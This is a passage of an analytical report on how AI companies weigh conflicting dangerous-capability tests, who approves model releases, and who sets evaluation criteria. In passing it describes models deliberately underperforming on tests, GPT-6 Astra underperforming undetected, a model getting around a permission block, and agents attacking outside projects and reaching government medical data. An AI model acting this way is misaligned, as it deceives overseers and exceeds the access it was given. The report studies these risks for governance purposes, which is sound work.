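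Companies can measure *C* better. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It also reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research from securing the systems on which it trains and tests models. Both burdens fall on the company, but a full estimate of *C* would also include the burden on users who wait longer for a useful model or whose legitimate work a filter blocks.

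Some safeguards are more burdensome than others, so a company can decide on each one separately. It can turn on monitoring that is easy to run when the chance of danger is 2% and delay a launch only when the chance is much higher. OpenAI sets a low threshold for pausing an activity. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. An unnecessary pause usually does little harm compared with an agent that keeps attacking something, so it makes sense to stop on weak evidence.

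### When the tests share a weakness

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is valid only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes would be correlated if, for example, a model recognizes both tests and deliberately underperforms, or if both tests use the same flawed automatic grader.

In the extreme case, tests A and B are as accurate as before, but B misses every dangerous model that A misses, and every false alarm from B is also a false alarm from A.

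| Results | Chance of danger if errors are independent | Chance of danger if errors overlap fully |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 86% | 57% |
| A positive, B negative | 17% | 18% |
| Both negative | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The overlap barely changes the chance that a model is dangerous when the tests conflict. (If it affected only the dangerous models, the chance would be 15%, and if it affected only the harmless ones, 21%.) It matters much more when the tests agree. Compared with the estimates that ignored the overlap, two positives are far less alarming, and a model that passes both tests is more than twice as likely to be dangerous. The fixed rules also stop being useful, because acting when either test is positive is now the same as following A alone, and acting only when both are positive is the same as following B alone.

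Companies may be examining the wrong cases, because they look for flaws when evaluations conflict but not when two tests with the same weakness both give reassuring results. A third evaluation is most useful if it could fail for different reasons than the first two. If those two tested the model's behavior, for example, the third could examine its internal workings.

### Unknown error rates

The example also assumed that the company knows how often its tests are wrong, which AI companies mostly do not. Medical researchers can try a test on patients whose diagnosis they already know. To measure the sensitivity of a test for weapons capability, a company would need models that it knew could help someone build a weapon, and it cannot safely confirm that by letting people try.

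OpenAI's framework aims for tests with high "recall" (sensitivity) and high "precision" (the share of flagged models that really are dangerous), but it sets no figure for either. Precision also depends on how common dangerous models are. Test A has a precision of 33% when 10% of models are dangerous and 82% when half are.

Error rates also vary with the conditions under which evaluators work. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside evaluators miss more dangers when they have limited access to a model, little information about it and little time. Apollo Research and the British institute AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time could also reduce false alarms, since evaluators could repeat tests and fix faults in them. The argument is plausible, but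 Charnock and colleagues reviewed practices and earlier research and did not measure how much access changes the error rates. Nobody can yet say how much the sensitivity of an evaluation would rise if evaluators had a month instead of a week.

A company that doesn't know test B's true sensitivity can still calculate whether it would change the decision. If the sensitivity were 0.80 instead of 0.60, the conflicting results would leave a 10% chance of danger, just low enough for the safety team to drop its demand for safeguards. If it were 0.30, the chance would be 27%, and the product team would demand safeguards too. Because the decision here depends on the unknown sensitivity, the teams should report a range of roughly 10% to 27%. When every plausible value leads to the same decision, the teams can stop arguing about the error rates.

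### Running a further test

OpenAI releases models often, so it runs quick automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", on every model that its framework covers. More thorough follow-ups, called "deep dives", check their findings by slower means, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

The SAG, OpenAI's review committee, can decide from the quick tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or recommend a deep dive if it needs more evidence. It can also ask for further tests of the safeguards or get an independent expert's opinion on the evidence. Under the framework, a deep dive does not automatically override the quick tests.

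Before paying for a more detailed investigation, the company should ask whether any result could change the decision. In the example, the chance of danger is 17%. The safety team acts when that chance is above 11%, and the product team when it is above 25%.

| Further test | Chance of danger after a positive | Chance of danger after a negative | Effect on the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90 | 63% | 4% | The teams agree, whatever the result |
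| Sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.60 | 24% | 12% | Neither team changes its mind |

The weaker test provides some information but is useless here. The stronger one would settle the dispute even if people disagreed about how much harm a catastrophe would do.

Without the test, the safety team would add safeguards now, at an expected cost of 0.83*C*, because there is an 83% chance that they are needless. With the test, the combined expected cost of both kinds of mistake falls to 0.36*C*. The test is therefore worth at most 0.47*C* to that team. If the laboratory bill and the delay come to more than that, the team should add the safeguards without testing.

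A company can reduce the downside of waiting by preparing in the meantime. Under OpenAI's framework, the company should start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision. With GPT-6 Astra, it similarly tightened its controls while investigating whether the model was Critical. The worst option is to release a model while the test is still running, because a company can lift a restriction later but cannot recall published weights.

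### The bias from retesting only the conflicts

A company will naturally reserve its in-depth investigations for results that conflict. This is sensible when deciding about one model, but misleading when the company uses the outcomes to judge how accurate its quick tests are.

Medical laboratories have made this mistake often enough that it has a name, discrepant resolution. Researchers compare a new test with an established one, send only the samples on which the two disagree to a third test, and then recalculate the new test's accuracy using the corrected answers. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae and Chlamydophila pneumoniae* reports that a new test disagreed with the established one on three of 58 samples for one of the two bacteria. After a third test, the new test's reported sensitivity rose from 91% to 100% and its specificity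 from 96% to 100%.

The new test may have been that good, but this procedure could not have shown otherwise. Retesting only the disagreements can turn the new test's apparent errors into correct answers, but it cannot reveal errors the two tests share, because the researchers never recheck the samples on which both agreed. Alula Hadgu criticized the practice in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996), and William Miller examined it further in *Bias in Discrepant Analysis* (1998).

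The 1,000 invented models show how large the bias can be. In this example, the company runs a perfect third test on every model where tests A and B disagree, and assumes that both are right whenever they agree.

| | True value | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if errors overlap fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of A | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Specificity of A | 80% | 81% | 84% |
| Sensitivity of B | 60% | 66% | 78% |
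| Specificity of B | 95% | 96% | 100% |

Every estimate is too high, even though the third test is never wrong. Test A appears to catch every dangerous model only because nobody checked the ten that both tests missed. The bias is worst when the two tests share a weakness, because they then agree on more wrong answers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed the problem in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. According to the FDA's announcement, the guidance identifies common inappropriate practices and gives special attention to discrepant resolution. Some laboratories now handle it well. For *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an independent laboratory retested the conflicting samples without knowing the original results, and the researchers reported its findings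 but did not use them to reclassify the disagreements. Others still report the improved figure. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* states that agreement on positive samples "improved" to 95.3% after further testing, although the third test left 34 of the 62 conflicts unresolved.

The remedy is to also retest some of the models on which the tests agree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits Meier (1998) with the idea of retesting a random sample of these, and works out how to estimate accuracy from the results. The sample may have to be large. In the example, both tests clear 688 models, four of them dangerous, and a random sample of 100 would miss all four more than half the time.

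AI companies do not have hundreds of models to sample, but they do have many thousands of test transcripts, so staff could read a random selection of those on which two automatic graders agree. A company could also occasionally do a deep dive on a model that every quick test had cleared. OpenAI's framework mentions "periodic deeper dives" to validate the quick tests, which could serve this purpose, but it lets the SAG clear a model on low scores alone. If the SAG always does so, OpenAI will not learn from its deep dives how often low scores are wrong.

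### Adversarial collaboration

A further test does little to settle a dispute if the losing side can explain the result away. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design the test together and agree in advance which results would count against each side's view.

Agreeing on a test is difficult. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* gives an insider's account of the problem in INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness. Supporters of each theory had to predict the result of every experiment, but some could do so only by making extra assumptions, so they had little confidence in their predictions. The need for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can also push researchers towards questions that neither side considers central, so even a clear result may not address their main disagreement.

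The best-known AI example concerns a much larger question than whether to release a model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 22 participants. Half were skeptics, mainly "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records, and half were experts concerned about AI. They read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030.

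Opinions moved very little. The median skeptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why opinions moved so little. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

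The project did find out what evidence each side would accept. Skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration of dangerous abilities, while concerned participants would worry less if years went by without one. The two groups usually cared most about different questions, so a test that persuaded one might not persuade the other. A company with two opposed teams may likewise need two further tests instead of one.

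*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that public figures made about AI on a podcast. Like the Institute's project, it finds that such disputes are mostly about forecasts and causes and only secondarily about morals. If release disputes are similar, teams that think they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be may actually disagree about how likely it is. The comparison is loose, though, because neither the podcast guests nor the forecasters were deciding whether to release a product.

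Disputes over narrower questions may be easier to settle. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought together psychologists who disagreed about whether members of a minority stand out to observers. The two camps ran two preregistered experiments, and their levels of confidence converged. Across many such projects, results are more mixed. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated, often because the work had shown when each side's theory held.

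Inside a company, a small version could take days. In the earlier dispute, a model got around a permission block in three of 1,000 office tasks. The alignment researcher called this a habit, and the engineer blamed an ambiguous instruction. To test these explanations, they agree to run 1,000 longer tasks with a clear instruction. The researcher predicts about six cases, while the engineer predicts about one in every 2,000 tasks. They agree that three or more cases would count against the engineer's explanation.

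The chance of seeing three or more cases is about 94% if the researcher is right and about 1.4% if the engineer is right. So for choosing between these two explanations, the new test has a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.986. Most AI evaluations have no known values for either. Someone who began undecided would end up 98% confident in the researcher's explanation after three or more cases, and 94% confident in the engineer's after two or fewer.

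Both explanations could still be partly right. In the British institute's tests, clearer instructions prevented most, but not all, of Astra's attacks on outside projects. Someone could cite the prevented attacks as evidence that the instructions were at fault, or the remaining ones as evidence that the model was. Before running such a test, the teams also need to agree on what the company will do if the result partly supports both explanations.

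## Who makes the final decision at AI companies

When two teams still disagree after more testing, someone with authority has to decide. The main public evidence of who decides is the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which vary greatly in how much they reveal. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic last revised its policy in July 2026. The newest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared in April, but Google names the body that approves its releases only in a separate publication, *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also dates from April, when Meta announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework from xAI (2026) took effect on June 30.

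| Company | Who tests and drafts | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research teams for each risk area | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The board |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions first |
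| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | The Launch Review forum | Not stated |
| Meta | Staff from several disciplines, with outside experts where appropriate | Research or product teams, and other reviewers as needed | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated, but the board has general oversight |
| xAI | Not stated | Legal and compliance reviewers | Not stated | Not stated |

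"Not stated" means only that these documents give no answer. The company may still have a clear internal rule.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's SAG advises on the final decision but does not make it. Suppose a virology quiz suggests that a model has reached the High threshold and a laboratory study suggests that it hasn't. The group's members discuss how sound the two methods are, and if they can't agree, the chair settles the group's position. The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

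Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI reasonably wants some continuity along with fresh views. But a member who keeps advising against releases needs the person who wanted those releases to reappoint them. Members may therefore be more careful about when they object, even if nobody has ever lost a seat for objecting.

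Another clause lets leadership decide without the SAG. OpenAI explains that the SAG has no power to "filibuster", so it cannot block a release by never finishing its review. Any advisory committee could stall in this way, but the clause covers much more than stalling. It doesn't require a deadlock or an emergency, and OpenAI has a separate fast-track procedure for urgent risks. As written, the clause would let the chief executive skip the SAG on an ordinary release.

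The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but only if directors know about the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. However, the framework does not require leadership to send the committee every decision, or to tell it when leadership has rejected the SAG's advice.

OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. OpenAI promises to tell the public why it deployed a model, but it doesn't promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. If leadership overruled the SAG, employees who asked could therefore find out, but the public might not.

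### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the safety policy, make the final decision. Internal experts first assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The two decision-makers receive this criticism along with the report, so a team whose test result was rejected in the draft can still make its case to them.

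Anthropic's policy does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) disagree. It seems to require both to approve, which would let either of them block a release. How much protection this offers depends on how independent the RSO is, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or whom they report to.

After approving a report, the two must send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's policy gives neither body an explicit power to reverse the decision, although a board can ordinarily replace a chief executive. OpenAI's board does have the power to overrule decisions, but it has no right to be told of each one.

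Anthropic might conclude that AI as a whole poses a high risk, but that its own model adds little because competitors' models are already available. If this reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the report alone. They need advance approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The extra check makes sense because every company can use the argument at the same time. If three companies have equally dangerous models, each can justify a release by pointing to the other two, and all three release. But the policy does not define a "major role", and the RSO's duties include interpreting the policy. The RSO may therefore judge whether a decision needs approval while being one of the two people making it.

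Other companies allow similar reasoning with fewer checks. OpenAI may lower its safeguards without its board's approval if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must also judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google treats what other public models can do as an ordinary factor in deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

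Anthropic's steps for collecting criticism and informing the board apply only to Risk Reports, which the company publishes periodically, not with every model. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. But for individual models, the policy provides only that the RSO approves relevant decisions and that the LTBT receives regular briefings. A dispute about one launch could therefore end before the board sees any written criticism.

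### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a capability threshold can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework's one-paragraph section on governance states that Google has clearly defined everyone's responsibilities, but it doesn't list them.

In the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI, writing in a personal capacity, welcomes much of the new version but objects that this paragraph leaves out who makes which decisions, how staff escalate a problem, who can block a deployment, and what happens when teams disagree.

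Google says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that a council of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board complements the various launch reviews. This account doesn't explain how the forum would handle disagreement among its evaluators.

Meta names two decision-makers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, but is less clear about how they share the job. They first assign the model a risk level (moderate or lower, high, or critical), usually based on tests without safeguards, and that level determines which protections the model needs. Once those are in place, staff assess the remaining risk, and one of the two executives orders more testing, requires more protection or approves the release.

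Meta says either the Chief AI Officer or the director can make this final decision, but in its section on accountability, it requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The difference would matter if the two disagreed. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so the director probably could not release a model against that officer's wishes and might not be able to stop a release either.

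Meta promises that the reports it publishes with its models will describe the internal governance process that led it to recommend deployment. If a model is likely to be more dangerous than those it has already tested on users, Meta also requires a preliminary assessment before testing it on a limited share of them. An A/B test would then follow a safety decision instead of helping to justify one.

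xAI names no person or committee that approves a release. Its governance section mentions only legal and compliance reviews and the management of risks over a model's life. Elsewhere it refers to "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents, but it does not give them authority over releases.

### Whether any framework has a rule for contradictory results

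Only three of the five frameworks identify who decides. All five companies rely heavily on judgment when evaluations contradict each other. OpenAI calls for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how robust the methods were. xAI similarly calls for an "overall judgment" that considers how reliable the evaluations are. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic asks for a strong argument, and Meta's rules on governance and risk levels combine many assessments without weighting them.

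The frameworks do contain partial rules, most of which favor caution:

- OpenAI treats capability scores as lower bounds and makes allowances when a model seems to be underperforming on purpose.
- Google has a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when those abilities mean that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.
- Meta rates a model high if deploying it could substantially contribute to any one of the dangerous scenarios on its list. A reassuring result in cybersecurity therefore cannot cancel out an alarming one in biology.

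OpenAI's framework also treats high and low scores differently. The SAG may clear a model on low automated scores alone, but if the model exceeds an indicative threshold, the framework's listed next steps are to apply safeguards or investigate further. These steps are only examples, so the SAG could still conclude that a high score was misleading.

None of these rules settles a conflict between two tests of the same ability, such as a virology quiz and a laboratory trial. Meta's rule works across scenarios, and OpenAI's lower bound doesn't determine how much a failed trial should count. A company outside these five may have such a rule, since METR's list of twelve published policies also includes those of Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA.

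Leaving these conflicts to judgment is defensible because no simple rule would suit every risk. In the earlier calculations, the cautious rule restricted many harmless models and the permissive one missed many dangerous ones. But when decisions depend more on judgment, it matters more who makes them and what they stand to gain from a release.

A company can keep that discretion and still commit to explaining its decisions in writing, though the value of the explanation depends on who gets to read it. In its framework for meeting legal requirements, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. If the chief executive sided with the laboratory trial, for example, the company could record that a new trial with a stronger model would reopen the question.

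### The reorganization of OpenAI's Preparedness team

Someone has to collect and compare conflicting results before anyone can weigh them. OpenAI's arrangements for this changed in the summer of 2026, and the company disputes how the press described the change.

In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, only weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company described the move as streamlining before a stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin was mainly concerned that no single team now had the whole picture.

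The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and pointed to the research leaders for each risk area, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the spokesperson's response.

Both sides say the work is divided by subject, so they mainly disagree about whether the people doing it still form a team. OpenAI's legal framework from May 2026 lists a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems as separate posts, but the spokesperson's quoted statement doesn't mention a Head of Preparedness. OpenAI may have dropped the post, or the statement may just have been brief.

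The reorganization did not formally change who makes the final decision, because the 2025 framework gives the Preparedness team no vote, but it could affect what the decision-makers learn. For example, GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform undetected is a finding about the model's behavior that also casts doubt on low scores in biology and cybersecurity. A single team would be well placed to connect these results, but if the work is divided, Jain or the SAG may have to do it.

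The new arrangement could also have benefits. Specialists who work alongside researchers in their own field may design better tests, and reporting to one head of safety should help them coordinate. Neither account includes evidence on whether the change has improved or worsened OpenAI's evaluations.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on responsibility. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define who is responsible for managing serious risks at every level of the organization. These responsibilities must include oversight, day-to-day ownership of the risks, support and monitoring, and assurance that the process works. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document that draws mainly on the Code, also has sections on giving these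 people enough resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

A company can meet these duties without deciding in advance how it will resolve a disagreement. Google's short paragraph on governance closely follows the Code's wording about defining responsibilities across all levels but leaves open who can block a release.

For EU purposes, OpenAI also gives oversight of serious risks to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the same models under the main framework. The published documents don't explain what would happen if the two disagreed about a release.

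Under the Code, independent evaluators test a model by default, in addition to the company's own testing. The Code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for companies that search for qualified evaluators but find none. OpenAI's framework is looser, stating that the company "may" obtain outside help.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their internal governance and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report how involved outside evaluators were with a new model, but they don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. Neither law requires a company to get government permission before releasing a model, so the final decision stays with the company.

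Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information.

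The weakness of the external review is that it usually comes after Anthropic has made its decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. An outside reviewer could still embarrass the company into changing course. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and hopes to move the review earlier.

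### The case for taking the decision away from the company

Writing about the canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson argues that governments should be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Jackson objects to OpenAI because it repeatedly failed to contain its own models and apparently didn't tell officials for weeks after its agents got into Australian government medical data. Jackson also objects to private companies in general because commercial pressure gives them, especially those that are behind, a reason to ignore safety concerns.

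The general objection matters more because it would apply even if OpenAI had a perfect record. When several companies could each release a dangerous model, overall safety depends on the least careful one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, suggests that the companies differ widely. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Anthropic also led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in the other, risk assessment, partly because of its broader set of evaluations.

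The Future of Life Institute's grades reflect its reviewers' judgment and cover far more than who approves a release. The Institute calls the EU a leader in regulating AI safety, yet Mistral, the top European company, came last. Rules that mainly require a company to describe its own process may do little to improve its decisions.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It writes in its policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this voluntarily until governments are ready. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that also bind its competitors, but an outside judge could rule against Anthropic.

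A regulator would face the same contradictory evaluations as the company, often with less time and less access to the model. It would also be biased toward delay, because the public is more likely to blame it for a disaster it allowed than for a useful model it delayed. But an outside decision would remove the conflict of interest, since someone who gains nothing from the launch would decide whether an unclear result was good enough.

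### The case for one accountable executive

The best argument for giving one executive the final decision is that everyone then knows whose decision it was. If a committee of nine votes five to four to release a model that later causes harm, each of the five can say that four others also voted for it. An executive who must personally accept the remaining risk has more reason to read the dissenting evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers should show that they understand a safety case, which also works best when there is an identifiable person to question.

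Who makes the decision can also affect how quickly a company acts. Within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, OpenAI was pausing some internal work and had put monitors on every use of the model as an agent, including in training. A company that needed several committees to agree might have taken days to do the same.

An executive is accountable only if other people can see the decision and do something about it. Suppose a chief executive rejects the safety advisers' recommendation and thereby adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe. There is a 99% chance that this catastrophe will not happen and the decision will look like good judgment. Waiting for bad outcomes is therefore a poor way to hold anyone responsible for rare risks. The board would have to examine the reasoning at the time of the decision, but OpenAI's framework does not require leadership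 to report when it rejects the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

The need for speed is a much better reason to let one person stop work than to let one person release a model, because a company can undo a mistaken pause but not always a mistaken release. A company could reasonably let the chief executive or the head of safety halt a model alone, but require the board's approval for a release that the safety advisers oppose. Anthropic already requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) when its case depends heavily on competitors' models.

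Such a rule would slow some good releases and put more pressure on the advisers, because their objections would now have consequences. A chief executive who appointed the advisers could avoid the extra step by choosing people who rarely object. At OpenAI, the rule would probably work only if the board also took over appointments to the SAG.

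## Who sets and changes the test criteria

The person who approves a release compares the evidence with criteria that someone chose earlier. These include which risks to test for, how dangerous a model must be to need stronger safeguards, which tests to run, and what score counts as a warning. Whoever sets the criteria can therefore decide a dispute before anyone weighs the evidence. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36% on the biology test ProtocolQA, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 54%. If the threshold had been 40%, the same score would have been a warning sign.

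### Choosing a criterion after seeing the results

Suppose a company has five reasonable criteria for calling a model safe, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each one. A team that picks one criterion before testing will clear a dangerous model 30% of the time. If the team can instead pick after seeing the results, it can clear the model whenever it passes at least one of the five, which happens about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵) if the criteria are independent.

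A pass is then also much weaker evidence that the model is harmless. The table assumes that a harmless model has a 90% chance of passing each criterion. The last column divides that chance by a dangerous model's chance of passing.

| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Harmless model passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one criterion before testing | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| Pick one after seeing the results | 83% | Over 99.9% | 1.2 |
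| Require all five | 0.24% | 59% | 243 |

Real criteria overlap, so the true figure for choosing a criterion after the tests would be lower than 83%, though never below 30%. A cautious team can misuse the same freedom by choosing the most alarming criterion, which would let it find a failure for 41% of harmless models (1 − 0.9⁵).

Test criteria can end up favoring a model without anyone acting in bad faith. Staff who expect the model to be safe may look hard for faults in a test it failed and accept a test it passed. Each correction they make could be right, but errors that helped the model could remain.

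### Who may change what

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the company's safety framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. Leadership also decides whether to release models, so the same executive can approve both a model and the rules for judging it. Anthropic separates the two jobs somewhat. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of what changed.

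The board approves the policy's wording, but many disputes depend on more detailed choices. The RSO decides how to interpret the wording. Neither company's framework makes clear who sets the pass mark for an individual test. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds in advance but doesn't name the person or committee responsible.

Anthropic's first policy provided for its board to approve evaluations in advance, but the company dropped this in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. Its experts now have to argue that a model is safe enough, and they can choose the tests that support the argument. Colleagues can criticize that choice when they review a draft Risk Report, but by then they may already know the results.

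Even the earlier rules left room for changes the board had not approved. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an update was required. The company believed the new tasks were a stronger test, and they may well have been, but outsiders learned of the switch only afterwards.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review doesn't cover substantive outcomes, so reviewers could confirm that the board had approved a new threshold without assessing whether the threshold was good.

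### Why criteria have to change

Test criteria become useless if a company never revises them. Once models score near the maximum on a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on most of Anthropic's automated research tests, the company has to replace that test with a harder one and set a new pass mark.

A fixed criterion can also turn out to be too cautious. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. By October 2024, the company had concluded that this ability, at the level specified, did not justify those safeguards. It changed the threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. In the same revision, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to test often instead of improving their methods.

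Critics accept some of this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a company that could never relax its rules would have to avoid strict ones. But Mowshowitz wants a much higher bar for changes prompted by a pending event, and expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

A revision is justified if the company would have made it regardless of the pending result. Outsiders can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the company made the change before it knew the result and whether someone without a stake in the launch approved it. Replacing a test that has become too easy with a harder one is easier to defend than removing it. If a change cannot wait, the company can judge the pending model by both the old and the new criterion and publish both results. OpenAI did something similar when it reported Astra's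 scores on both the old and the new version of ExploitBench.

### Two revisions just before a release

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, a model's ability to convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on April 15, 2025, after deciding to concentrate on risks of severe harm that were plausible, measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told Fortune that this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

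OpenAI's reasoning is defensible, since influence on public opinion builds up over many conversations and a test before release may reveal little about it. But the company released o3 the next day, under the new framework. OpenAI had rated some earlier models, including GPT-4.5, as Medium for persuasion, and the old framework did not allow it to deploy a model that remained High after safeguards. There is no public evidence that o3 would have reached High. OpenAI could have removed the suspicion that it changed the framework to release o3 by publishing a persuasion rating for the model.

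On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a hostile government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get access through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the model, so protecting against them would not change the risk much. The company called the revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed to the timing and questioned whether Anthropic had relaxed the requirement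 because it could not meet it.

The explanation makes sense, but it does not depend on anything the company learned in May. Anthropic had revised the same policy on March 31 and could have made the change then. The timing does not show that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, but the company did not publish an assessment of its security against the old wording, which would have shown whether it met that standard.

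### From fixed levels to arguments

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective February 24, 2026, was a much larger change. The rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 tied deployment to fixed thresholds and required safeguards. Version 3.0 no longer lists the controls future models will need. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do.

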